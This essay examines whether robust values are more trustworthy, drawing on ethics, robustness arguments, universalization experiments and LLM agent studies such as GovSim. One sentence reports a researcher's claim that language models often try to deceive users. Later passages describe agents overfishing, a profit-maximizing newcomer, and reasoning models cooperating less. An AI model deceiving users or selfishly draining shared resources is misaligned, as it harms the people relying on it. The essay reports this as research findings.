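# Are values that hold across more people and longer times more trustworthy?

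## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

In ethics, a value is a standard an agent uses to rank outcomes or decide which actions are acceptable. Honesty, loyalty to one's family and getting rich are all values. A value's scope is the set of agents to whom it applies or whose interests count under it. This set might include only relatives, fellow citizens, all human beings, or every animal that can suffer. A value's time horizon is how far ahead consequences count or, among people who deal with each other repeatedly, how long they expect to keep doing so.

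Several writers have suggested that how widely a value holds is evidence of how good it is. In its strongest form, the claim is that if a value keeps working across more agents, more dealings between them and more years, that is a reason to trust it, and the reason gets stronger the further the value extends. The reasoning is that each extension gives a defective value another chance to fail. A rule that serves only one group conflicts with other people's interests as soon as it is applied to them. A policy whose harms develop slowly is more likely to be found out over a longer period. Cheating can succeed in a single deal but is harder to sustain when the victims remember it.

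The claim is that robust values tend to be more trustworthy than narrow ones, so it can be true even if some robust values are bad and some narrow ones are good. For example, a parent's special concern for their own child does not extend to all children, but few people trust it less for that.

### Who has proposed it

The most explicit version comes from a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Beyond Singularity (2025), in *Beyond Short-Termism*, begins with the complaint that human psychology pulls people toward short-term, self-centred decisions even when they profess something better. The proposed remedy, named Time × Scope, scores an action by adding up its effects on everyone at every time:

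U = Σₜ Σᵢ dᵗ × wᵢ × vᵢ(t)

Here t is time, say in years from now, and i stands for each individual or group that the action affects. The term vᵢ(t) measures how well or badly i fares at time t; Beyond Singularity has in mind a bundle of measures, among them suffering, freedom and the satisfaction of preferences. The weight wᵢ expresses how much i matters to whoever is doing the sum. The welfare discount factor d is the weight of welfare one year later relative to welfare now, and dᵗ applies it once for every year that passes. U is the total. (Beyond Singularity writes δ for d, but game theorists need δ for a different quantity, which comes up below.)

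Beyond Singularity illustrates this with a hydroelectric dam. With d at 0.9 and a weight of 0.2 on distant people, the recommendation is to build the dam, because cheap energy and jobs arrive soon and the ecological damage comes later. With d at 1.02, and weights of 1.4 on future people and 1.3 on animals, the recommendation is to leave the river alone. The post gives no figures for the benefits and harms, so the following ones are invented. Suppose the dam brings a town 100 units of benefit this year and does 150 units of harm to people downstream. At a weight of 0.2, the harm counts as 30, and the dam has a net benefit of 70. With the same benefit and harm but a weight of 1, the dam has a net loss of 50.

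The arithmetic cannot show that wider weights are better. Beyond Singularity assumes they are, and describes the ethical objective as moving further into the future and wider in moral concern, within constitutional limits. The post also concedes that a wrong choice of v corrupts the total whatever the other settings are. For example, a government that used obedience as v could extend its concern impartially to every human being for all time and still produce a tyranny.

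One reader, Ronen Bar, objected that the future becomes more uncertain the further ahead one looks. In reply, Beyond Singularity added another factor, ρ(t), for confidence in the forecast, which shrinks as t grows. It also suggested ignoring anything more than 250 years ahead unless ρ(t) exceeds 0.15. The change separates how much one cares about the future from how much one knows about it.

A second post, *What If Morality Is Both Objective and Subjective?* (Beyond Singularity, 2025), links reach to trust. It distinguishes "basic" norms, such as protecting children, whose consequences people have tested and widely acknowledge, from "high" norms, such as animal rights, which often have a wide scope and a long horizon but less certain effects. As confidence grows, a high norm can become a basic one, as opposition to child labour did. According to the post, norms that make this change approach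 objectivity because "they proved themselves, over time and across systems". The symbol ρ now means the probability that following the norm leads to the desired consequences, so a norm can have a high ρ even when what its supporters want is bad. Beyond Singularity cautions that the model is a tool for analysis and should not serve on its own as a design for future ethics.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues that some norms help civilizations survive and grow whether those norms govern individuals, groups or groups of groups.

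Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that common sense has a dreadful record in ethics, having once approved of wife-beating and plantation slavery. Karnofsky therefore thinks it would be useful to find an ethics whose decisions will look good in hindsight, after much further moral progress. Karnofsky's candidate combines a few consistently applied principles, a willingness to weigh every benefit against every harm, and concern for any being that can feel pleasure or pain. Karnofsky holds it with reservations and exempts some ordinary rules, such as the one against deceiving people, from the weighing. This test relies on the approval of people who have learned more. Later generations can stand in for those people only if morality has progressed in the meantime, which is part of what needs to be shown.

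### More agents, more dealings, more years

"More people and longer times" combines the number of agents, the number of interactions and the duration, which can vary separately. A rule that suits a few agents may not suit many. "Help yourself to anything in the fridge" works well for a couple, but in a house of twelve the milk soon runs out. Repeated interactions can also change an arrangement. Lending a neighbour a drill once is a small favour, but if the neighbour wants it every weekend, the arrangement will probably become mutual or end. Duration matters too, because some consequences take years to appear. A homeowner who puts off repairing the roof saves money in each of the first few years but may lose the ceiling in the tenth.

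The dimensions can vary separately. Two currency traders can deal with each other hundreds of times in one day, which involves many interactions but few agents and a short horizon. A firm that buries toxic waste acts once, but the effects may last for centuries. A family tradition can last two hundred years without ever having to satisfy an outsider. However, Beyond Singularity notes that d and w are not fully independent, since people who live later are also other people.

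The word "agents" is ambiguous too. A value may cover many people because many follow it, or because it counts the interests of many. A stakeholder is anyone an action affects, whether or not that person takes part in the interaction. Two neighbours who tip their garden waste over the fence onto a third neighbour's land may cooperate faithfully for years, but their arrangement harms the third neighbour, who is also a stakeholder.

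### What "robust" can mean

A value or norm persists when it survives in a population against rivals. Tipping in American restaurants persists, although many of the people who tip would be glad to see it end.

Much of the theory of persistence comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is from one agent's point of view, counting everything that agent cares about. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent gains by being the only one to change. When everyone at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down sees nothing, so standing is an equilibrium, though everyone might be happier sitting. In repeated encounters, the continuation factor δ is the weight of the next round relative to this one, or the chance that the next round takes place. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the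 next round counts as 9 today. δ is unrelated to the ethical weight d. A shopkeeper who retires tomorrow has a δ near 0 with the customers, but may still care as much about people in the next century as about people now.

Persistence could even count against a value. In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined ways good values might be inherently disadvantaged in competition. His example of a rival is a "locust-like" value system, whose only aim is to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. Whether such a system would win is an open question, but the definition of persistence does not exclude it.

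The second kind of robustness is endorsability, which means that a value's verdicts stay acceptable when we consider more people and later effects. For example, a ban on smoking in offices looked like a nuisance to smokers who considered only their own afternoon. The verdict in favour of the ban gets easier to accept once we also consider the colleagues at the next desk and everyone's lungs thirty years later. Endorsability doesn't depend on current popularity, so the verdict can be endorsable even though an office full of smokers might have repealed the ban within a week.

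The third kind, behavioural generalization, concerns a single agent who acts on the same value in situations unlike those in which the agent learned it. A child who learns at home not to take a sister's sweets may have learned to respect other people's things, or only to avoid being caught by a parent. The two lessons lead to the same good behaviour at home but to different behaviour when the child finds a stranger's wallet in the park. AI researchers would call the park "out of distribution", their term for a situation unlike those on which a system was trained.

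*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) is a test of this kind for AI models, measuring whether they generalize deep values or shallow preferences. It takes many of its deep values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, which includes justice, with definitions rewritten to suit an AI assistant. It leaves out gratitude because it was less clear in practice what a grateful assistant should do or refrain from doing, and because trial runs went poorly. The same difficulty applies to other values, since nobody can check whether an agent has carried a value into new circumstances without first settling what the value requires there.

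### Right, and reliably acted on

"Trustworthy" also has two senses. Trusting a value can mean thinking it is likely to be right, or expecting the people who hold it to act on it. A gang's code of silence can be wrong even though its members reliably follow it. A New Year's resolution to be more patient is very likely right, but people have often stopped acting on it by February.

The difference is plain in *Dialogue*, an online exchange from 2026 about whether there is a natural concept of goodness for minds to discover. One speaker, the AI researcher known as Davidad, thinks recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, roughly as a calculus student grasps differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. Davidad also grants that these models often try to deceive their users and do not act on the concept robustly. On that account, the models have found a value that is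 right but do not reliably follow it. The other speaker thinks that neither humans nor models have discovered such a concept, and that human moral intuitions and moral systems both fail badly outside familiar experience.

The disagreement is partly about endorsability (whether moral verdicts still seem right in situations far from those where they were formed) and partly about behaviour. Evidence on one is weak evidence on the other. Persistence and behavioural generalization bear most directly on whether people or machines will keep acting on a value, while endorsability bears more directly on whether they should. An argument from how long a norm has lasted to how right it is therefore needs an extra premise connecting the two.

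### How often would a bad value pass?

Philosophers of science have long studied a similar inference. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a study of the reasoning behind the first image of a black hole, calls a result robust when varied derivations, tests or lines of evidence converge on it. The classic example is Jean Perrin's 1913 argument that atoms are real, which relied on the agreement between many different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the count of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Varied evidence helps rule out the possibility that one faulty assumption produced the result, but only under the right conditions.

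When the conditions fail, agreement is very weak evidence. *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022) gives an example from population biology. If every model treats natural selection as the only force acting on population size, every model will predict an infinitely large population, which is absurd. Similarly, a thousand people may approve of a custom because it is good, or because they all grew up with it.

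How useful the test is therefore depends on how it treats values that do not deserve to pass. This idea is central to the account of evidence given by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. If everyone who turns up for an exam gets full marks, an employer cannot use the marks to judge who can do the work.

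Robustness is evidence for a value only if good values pass the test of robustness more often than bad ones. Suppose 100 good values and 100 bad ones are put to the same test, so that a value picked at random has a 50% chance of being good before we see its result. If 80 of the good values and 10 of the bad ones pass, then 80 of the 90 that pass are good, and a value that passes has an 89% chance of being good. If 60 of the bad values pass instead, that chance is only 57% (80 of 140), even though just as many good values passed.

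| Good values that pass | Bad values that pass | Chance that a value is good if it passes | Chance that it is good if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |

If p is the prior probability that a value is good, and g and b are the rates at which good and bad values pass the test, the probability that a value is good after it passes is pg / (pg + (1 − p)b). The last row of the table is the locust case, in which bad values last better than good ones and survival should lower one's trust. The result also depends on the prior, so someone who starts at 20% and sees a value pass the test in the top row ends at 67%, not 89%.

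Nobody has a complete list of good and bad values, so we have to use judgement to estimate how often each kind actually passes the test. Three mistakes are easy to make in these estimates.

The easiest mistake to make is comparing good values with an unrepresentative set of bad ones. Mayo illustrates the problem with swans. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, which makes "90% of swans are white" look infinitely better supported, but it hardly begins to rule out 30%. Mayo therefore objects to relying on a ratio between two hypotheses when they leave out other possibilities. (Mayo's tradition in statistics also rarely gives hypotheses prior probabilities, so the 50% prior above is not part of that account.) Open banditry may fail nine times in ten. But suppose half of all bad values are less conspicuous ones that suit the powerful, and these pass 90% of the time.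 The pass rate for bad values as a whole is then 50%, and a survivor's chance of being good falls from 89% to 62%.

Selective examples can also mislead. A writer who looks for ancient norms and lists only the admirable ones will make ancient norms look admirable. Mayo makes the same complaint about researchers who dredge their data for effects, because they were likely to find something impressive whether or not there was a real effect.

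The remaining mistake is to count one success several times over. Suppose a value passes two tests, each with pass rates of 80% and 60%. If the results are unrelated, 64 good values and 36 bad ones in each hundred pass both, and the chance of goodness rises to 64%. If every value that passes the first test is bound to pass the second, it stays at 57%. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, gives the general formula, which for values reads:

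Pr(E | good) / Pr(E | bad) = [S(E, good) / S(E, bad)] × the product of the separate ratios Pr(e | good) / Pr(e | bad)

E is the whole set of results, and e is each single result. S measures how closely the results are related. It is the probability of getting all of them, divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. When the second test adds nothing, S is 1.25 for good values and 1.67 for bad ones. The first factor is the ratio of these, 0.75, which exactly cancels the second pass's apparent contribution. For example, a custom that has lasted three centuries under one ruling family has not passed three separate tests.

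The formula also helps the defender of robustness. Dethier argues that agreement can support a conclusion without strict independence, and that the variation it needs is fairly modest. But agreement doesn't help us choose between hypotheses that can both be true. If every climate model's estimate of a quantity falls between 2 and 4 degrees, every estimate also falls between 1.5 and 4.5, and between 1 and 5. Moral rules overlap in the same way. "Keep your promises" and "keep the promises you made freely" almost always give the same verdict, so centuries of success under either rule support both and don't show whether we should keep a promise made at gunpoint.

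All of this requires a way to tell good values from bad without relying on robustness. Beyond Singularity nearly gives that up by treating moral objectivity as "an emergent property of distributed agreement". If wide and lasting agreement is what makes a norm right, then by definition no wrong norm can have it, and no case from history or the laboratory could count against the claim. Testing the claim requires judging values on other grounds, such as whether they seriously harm people who had no say in them.

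## A fishing hook that is harmless unless everyone uses it

Twenty vacationers fish in the same lake, and they catch few enough fish for the stock to last. Then a new hook comes on the market that would let each of them catch many more. The hook does no harm if fewer than three of them use it, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. One vacationer, John, wants to use the hook. He has talked to all the others and knows that none of them will. Is it wrong for John to use it?

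The psychologists Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, put this question to people recruited online. Some read that the other nineteen vacationers had no interest in the hook, because they had enough fish and enjoyed fishing slowly. The rest read that all nineteen wanted to use it but had decided not to because they worried about the lake. In both versions, the hook would bring John more fish and harm nobody. Yet 76% of those who read the first version found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 44% of those who read the second (n = 608).

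Levine and colleagues explain the gap by universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. This tests a rule on more people before they follow it. The rule "use the hook if you want to" works well while one or two people want to, but ruins the lake once eight do. The case therefore favours the idea that values deserve more trust when they hold across more people, because a flaw that is invisible with one user becomes obvious with twenty.

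### What people compare when they universalize

Let U(n) be the total welfare of everyone involved when n people do something. Levine and colleagues call a situation a threshold problem when U(n) does not fall if only one or two people act, but drops steeply somewhere between a few and many. Each armed robbery, by contrast, makes things worse by about the same amount, so people can see what is wrong with it without imagining many people doing it.

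Someone who universalizes compares two imaginary worlds. In one, everyone feels bound not to use the hook, so nobody does, and welfare is U(0). In the other, everyone feels free to use it. The number of people who would then do so is nᵢ, the number of interested parties, and welfare is U(nᵢ). The model turns the comparison into a probability that a person will find the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

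The number τ is how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β is how far people lean towards disapproval when the two worlds are equally good. As an invented example, let τ be 2 and β be −1, and let welfare be 0 while the lake is healthy and −1 once the fish are gone. If nobody else is interested, the two worlds are equally good and the probability of approval is 73%. If all nineteen are interested, it is 27%. The formula does not include the number of people who will actually use the hook.

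That omission separates universalization from its rivals. A person who cares only about actual consequences should approve of John's hook in both versions of the story. A more pessimistic person might expect the nineteen to start using the hook eventually, and ask whether John's could be the one that ruins the lake. That person should disapprove most when between three and seven people are interested, and less when nineteen are, because the lake would then be ruined with or without John's hook.

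People might also disapprove because they take the others' restraint as a sign of a community norm against the hook. To check, Levine and colleagues wrote a version in which everyone else sticks to traditional fishing out of personal conviction, unaware of any limit on the lake. When the fish population would collapse if more than five people used the hook, 51% of participants found John's act acceptable, compared with 93% when there was no limit (n = 250). The neighbours behaved the same way in both cases, so a norm cannot explain the difference.

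Fairness might explain some of it, since John benefits from everyone else's restraint only if the lake has a limit. A separate group considered several reasons why John's act might be wrong when the others were holding back. In that group, 86% were convinced by "If everyone did that, the outcome would be bad," but 56% also accepted that the act was unfair.

Most people did not universalize. In another experiment, each participant judged John's act six times, with the number of other interested vacationers ranging from 0 to 19. The act was acceptable every time to 55% of participants and never acceptable to 18%. Only 27% changed their answer as the numbers changed. Among that 27%, approval fell most sharply around the point where the fish would start to die, whether that was at about four users or about ten. Levine and colleagues excluded half of the 700 participants in this experiment for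 failing questions that checked whether they had understood and accepted the story. The percentages therefore describe only people who accepted that nobody would copy John, which is hard to believe when many others are fishing the same lake.

Children show traces of the same reasoning. Levine and colleagues told 191 children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. In one version, no other child in the story wants a stone. In the other, all of them do but have decided to leave the path intact. More participants said taking the stone was okay in the first version, but the effect was small. Among those who judged both versions, 79% gave the same answer to both, 14% changed their answer in the expected direction and 6% changed it in the opposite direction.

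### Kant, Hare and the best set of rules

These experiments show how some people judge John, but not whether they are right. The majority who approved every time have a decent case, since nobody is worse off. To condemn John, we need an argument that the harm that would result if everyone used the hook counts against him even when he is the only one using it.

The best-known argument comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that we should act only on principles we could will as universal laws. Kant called the principle behind an act its maxim, which includes what the person means to do and why. One of his examples is a man who needs money and borrows it with a promise to repay, knowing he never will. His maxim is roughly "When I need money, I will get it by making a promise I don't intend to keep."

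If everyone short of money did this, and everyone knew it, lenders would stop believing such promises and nobody could get a loan by making one. The man's plan relies on a trust that would not exist if everyone acted as he does. Kant's followers call this a contradiction in conception. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues for reading it as a practical contradiction, meaning that the man's method would no longer achieve his purpose.

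Other maxims could be universal laws without defeating themselves, but nobody could rationally want them to be. This is a contradiction in the will, and Kant's example is a comfortable man who resolves never to help anyone. The lying promise also fails this test. Even if lenders were so forgetful that false promises worked forever, the borrower's own plans would sooner or later depend on somebody else's word. He cannot consistently want those plans to succeed and also want a world in which anyone short of money may deceive him.

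The hook looks like a contradiction in conception, because John wants more fish and there would be no fish if everyone used it. Levine and colleagues tested whether this contradiction is what bothers people by giving John a different job. He now runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would increase his profits. The fishermen would profit from the oil too, but if too many boats used it, the fish would die. John doesn't need fish, so his plan would work just as well if everyone copied it. Participants still judged him in much the same way: 71% approved when the fishermen had no interest in the oil and 42% when they did. They were counting the welfare of everyone on the lake, which can suffer even when John's plan doesn't defeat itself.

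The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare had a test that covers the tour boat more easily. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that anyone who says a person ought to do something is prescribing it for every case with the same general features, whoever is in it. Suppose Ann owes Ben money, Ben owes Carol money, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. If Ben says he ought to have Ann locked up, he must also accept that Carol ought to have him locked up. Even if Ben owed nothing, he would have to consider an imaginary case in which he did. Similarly, John would have to endorse the oil for a case in which he is one of the fishermen.

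Levine and colleagues' model is closest to rule consequentialism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, describes the British philosopher Derek Parfit's attempt to derive this theory from Kant's ethics. Parfit started from a revised version of Kant's principle, that everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. He then argued that these are the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. If he was right, Kantians and rule consequentialists would approve of the same acts. His most questionable claim is that people who would do badly under the best principles could still rationally will them.

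### Dentists, tennis players and fanatics

Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming a dentist isn't wrong, so a test that rules it out must contain a mistake. Levine and colleagues avoid the problem by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do something, rather than if everyone did it. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and few people want to, so nᵢ is small and no harm follows. This works, though it makes the verdict depend on other people's tastes. If half the population wanted to be dentists, each of them would seem to be doing wrong. A defender can reply that hardly anyone wants to be a dentist without patients. Most people's maxim is to take up dentistry if they can make a living at it, which would limit the number of dentists.

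Barbara Herman, an American philosopher who defends Kant, discusses a person who plays tennis on Sunday mornings, when the neighbours are in church and the courts are empty. If everyone did the same, the courts would be full and the plan would fail, just as the lying promise would. The best reply is that the player's real maxim is to play when the courts are quiet. If everyone adopted that maxim, people would spread themselves across the week, and it would still work about as well as it could. Restating the lying promise in this way doesn't save it, because "Deceive people whenever they are trusting" still relies on trust that would be destroyed if everyone adopted it.

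Both replies depend on describing the maxim correctly, and a clever person could describe it in a way that suits them. Levine and colleagues raise this problem but don't solve it. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule could be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on 17 July. A rule that allowed only people named John to use the hook would save the lake and still let John use it.

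Kantians answer that a maxim is the principle a person really acts on, so we can find it by asking what the person would have done if the details had been different. If John would still have used the hook on 18 July, or if his parents had named him Peter, then the date and the name are not part of his maxim. Hare also rules out proper names. John might avoid using a name by exempting left-handed men with red boats, but Hare would make him endorse the exemption for an imaginary case in which someone else fits that description instead of him. Most people who invent an exemption for themselves will not accept it in that case. This answer rightly leaves room for honest exceptions. Ambulance drivers may go through red lights, and even people who never drive an ambulance would want them to.

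Fanatics are harder to deal with. Hare imagined a Nazi who wants all Jews killed, and who sincerely wants to be killed himself if he turns out to be Jewish. The Nazi is monstrous but consistent, because he prescribes the same treatment for everyone with the same features. In 1963, Hare granted that argument could not defeat such a person, and took comfort in how rare such people are. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that someone who fully understands what victims suffer will come to want, as strongly as they do, not to suffer it in their place. The Nazi's wish would then have to outweigh the combined wishes of all his victims, which it almost certainly could not. This reply is stronger, but it has to weigh everyone's interests because consistency alone does not rule out the Nazi's view.

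The same thing happens in *Morality as Cooperation Part II* (Hutchins, 2024), an essay on the rules that intelligent agents might work out among themselves. Hutchins argues that a code permitting an agent to kill or subjugate others is "logically inconsistent" because it cannot be universal. But a warlord who is happy to let every other warlord try to kill or subjugate him does not contradict himself, though he may end up dead. His code fails a different requirement that Hutchins adds, that a good rule must generally help other agents pursue their own aims when everyone follows it.

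Weighing interests can also fail if the sum leaves out someone affected. If U counts only the twenty vacationers, a rule that lets them throw rubbish into the stream flowing out of the lake will pass, whatever it does to the town downstream. Universalization is good at catching values that only work because other people show restraint. It is much worse at catching a cruelty that its supporters would accept for themselves or whose victims are left out of the sum, so a value that passes may still be bad.

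### When other people do not comply

Suppose eighteen of the other vacationers have already started using the hook, so the lake will run out of fish whatever John does. The comparison between U(0) and U(nᵢ) still gives the same result, so John must leave his hook at home even though the others will catch the last fish. A rule that works very well when everyone follows it can be useless or worse when many people don't.

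Parfit discussed this objection at length in *On What Matters* (2011). If everyone refused to use violence, the world would be peaceful, but people who refuse while others attack may leave innocent victims undefended. The natural repair is to add an exception, such as "Never use violence except to resist someone who does." But Parfit showed that if everyone follows this rule, nobody starts a fight, so the exception never applies and could be anything. The rule "Never use violence, but if anyone does, kill as many people as you can" would produce the same peaceful world, so it would pass too.

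Some rule consequentialists have tried to bring the imaginary world closer to ours. Brad Hooker judges rules by what would happen if about 90% of people accepted them, and includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters even if that means breaking other rules. Michael Ridge averages the consequences over every level of acceptance, from nobody to everybody. Abelard Podgorski argued in *Wouldn't It Be Nice?* (2018) that the problem is broader than these repairs address, because it affects any theory that tells us what to do by evaluating worlds that differ from ours in more than what is up to us. For example, under Ridge's average, a rule might win because it does great good when 30% of people accept it, and we might have to follow it in a society where 80% accept it and it causes misery.

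The best reply is that asking "What if everyone did that?" draws attention to a shared burden rather than forecasting anything. Nineteen people want the hook but do without it for the sake of the lake, and John is trying to escape that burden. This explains why his act could be wrong even though it hurts nobody. It also explains why the case changes when eighteen people already use the hook, because there is no longer any shared restraint for him to exploit. On this view, however, universalization is no longer a complete guide. It can identify a rule that would be worth having if people kept it, but to know what to do when they don't, we need to look at what they are actually doing.

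What other people do also affects whether universalizers last. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a study of why people reject unfair offers of money, draws on a result by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who showed that universalization reasoning can be evolutionarily stable. In Alger and Weibull's model, an agent who does x while a partner does y tries to maximize

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

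Here π(x, y) is the agent's own payoff, and π(x, x) is the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. The number κ runs from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1, for one who considers only what would happen if both acted alike. Alger and Weibull found that the value of κ that can resist rivals equals the degree to which agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. If everyone meets at random, that degree is 0, so selfishness is what resists rivals. Universalization can therefore persist in a village of like-minded people and die out in a crowd of strangers, although the reasoning behind it is no better or worse in either place.

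### A fishery run by AI agents

Hutchins admits that thought experiments about moral rules are prone to wishful thinking, and suggests running real experiments on groups of agents. Piatti, Jin and colleagues had built a suitable one earlier the same year, in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Their simulation, GovSim, puts five AI agents in charge of a shared resource. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

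In the fishing version, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishery is finished, and if it lasts twelve months, the agents succeed. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

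If the lake holds h tons and the agents together take x, next month's stock is 2(h − x), so it stays level when they take half. A full lake supports a total catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Their total catch is 160 tons, compared with 600 over a year at 10 tons each.

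In this lake, unlike John's, one agent can do damage by overfishing alone. When the others take their full 10 tons, its eleventh ton leaves two tons fewer for next month. An agent could work that out just by forecasting the effects of its own catch, so restraint in GovSim does not prove that an agent is universalizing.

More than half of the models from early 2024 averaged less than two months before the resource collapsed. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, lasted 9.3 months on average and completed the year in 53% of its runs. Piatti and colleagues then added one sentence to each agent's memory, telling it that the shared resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a specified amount. Across the models they tested this way, the sentence extended survival by an average of 4 months and raised each agent's total catch by 29 tons or the equivalent.

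Another experiment tested how well cooperation holds up when a newcomer arrives. Four GPT-4o agents, without the added sentence, had three months to establish sustainable fishing. Then a fifth joined them, instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the welfare of the others. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a huge catch in its first month and cut back after the others argued with it.

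Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, mixed good and bad managers of the lake and found that the proportions mattered a great deal. A group of four agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and one on the weaker GPT-4o-mini still lasted the year. When a second GPT-4o-mini agent replaced one of the four, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three GPT-4o-mini agents the lake was empty after a month. GPT-4o-mini agents agreed to catch less once the others complained, but nobody could complain until after the first catch, which was sometimes too late. This illustrates the compliance problem, since a catch of 10 tons each is the right rule if all five agents keep it but doesn't protect the lake from an agent that won't. Every GovSim group here has five members, so these results don't show how cooperation changes as groups grow.

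### A principle or a number?

The sentence that Piatti and colleagues added invites the agent to imagine everyone doing the same, and also gives it the result of a calculation. Either could explain the longer survival. Piatti and colleagues suspected that many models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of taking too much. Other test results fit that explanation, since models that were better at calculating the sustainable limit in separate questions, with no group involved, kept the resource alive for longer.

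Curvo and colleagues reran the fishing game three times with each model. Their results, some of which are below, help to separate the number from the principle. The catch is the average total per agent over the whole run, so an agent that takes 10 tons every month for a year catches 120 tons.

| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it | Catch without it (tons) | Catch with it (tons) |
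|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29 | 89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 66 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 33 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 120 | 120 |

GPT-4o's row is the most revealing. Without the sentence, its agents kept the lake alive but caught far less than they could have. With it, they caught 45 tons more. An overcautious agent should take more fish after learning the limit, but not after a lesson in restraint. GPT-4o-mini went from emptying the lake in the first month to the highest sustainable catch, which is also what we'd expect from an agent that had just learned the limit.

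Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested the distinction directly and reached the same conclusion. The sentence improved survival mainly because of its numerical instruction, not its principle. Across a wider set of prompts, explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical advice. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tried versions of universalization at several levels of abstraction. Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied, presumably because they can do more of the arithmetic themselves.

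The agents were already supposed to look after their long-term income, so the sentence mostly gave them the figure they needed to do that. There is little sign that it made them care about anyone they had not cared about before.

Agents can even get the benefits of universalization with no values to speak of. In *Kant-Q* (2026), simple learning programs fish the GovSim lake without using language. They learn by trial and error, but the algorithm makes them look for a single action for all five to take. The lake lasts all twelve months and each program catches the full 120 tons. For a person such as John, the whole difficulty is the temptation to take more while others hold back, which the algorithm rules out for the programs.

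A recent experiment shows how much the number matters, even to agents that think about sharing. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran all three versions of GovSim on a newer model, Qwen3.5, with no discussion between agents and without the universalization sentence. With a standard prompt, the resource lasted for an average of 27% of the twelve months. Three methods had each agent predict the others' behaviour and respond to it, and these averaged between 16% and 47%. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. The average rose to 85% with a method in which each agent worked out from the situation how the group should divide the resource. When one step was removed from that method, the agents divided up the entire stock instead of only the part that would grow back. Even an equal split of the entire stock leaves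 nothing for the next month, and survival fell to 58%.

Better reasoning helps most when ruining the resource is bad for the agent doing the reasoning, as in GovSim. Van Erven and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length did better in that game than general-purpose models of similar size. But an agent that can calculate the sustainable catch can also work out when it would gain by leaving the saving to others. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), which used six economic games about cooperation and punishment, reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary ones, and groups with more of them earned less over repeated rounds. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites further studies in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

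Arithmetic explains only part of the results, however. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishing game into a mathematically equivalent game about housework, in which five housemates must make some sacrifice to clear away rubbish before the house becomes unliveable. Llama-2-13B, which had ruined the lake in a month with or without the sentence, kept the house habitable for all twelve months. The agents in this version sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from human writing that people share chores. If so, the models did not apply what they had learned about sharing a house to sharing a lake.

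Wording can also change what agents do without giving them any new figures. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests eight newer models in a harsher version of the fishery, where each agent needs 7 tons a round to survive. In some runs, the agents can write laws and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, no one starved during the twelve rounds in 52.5% of runs without lawmaking and 75% of runs with it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the worst setting, the lake eventually yields only 28 tons a round, or 5.6 tons per agent. Equal shares are then too small to live on, so a rule that every agent followed in the same way would starve them all. No group avoided starvation without lawmaking, and only 2.5% did with it.

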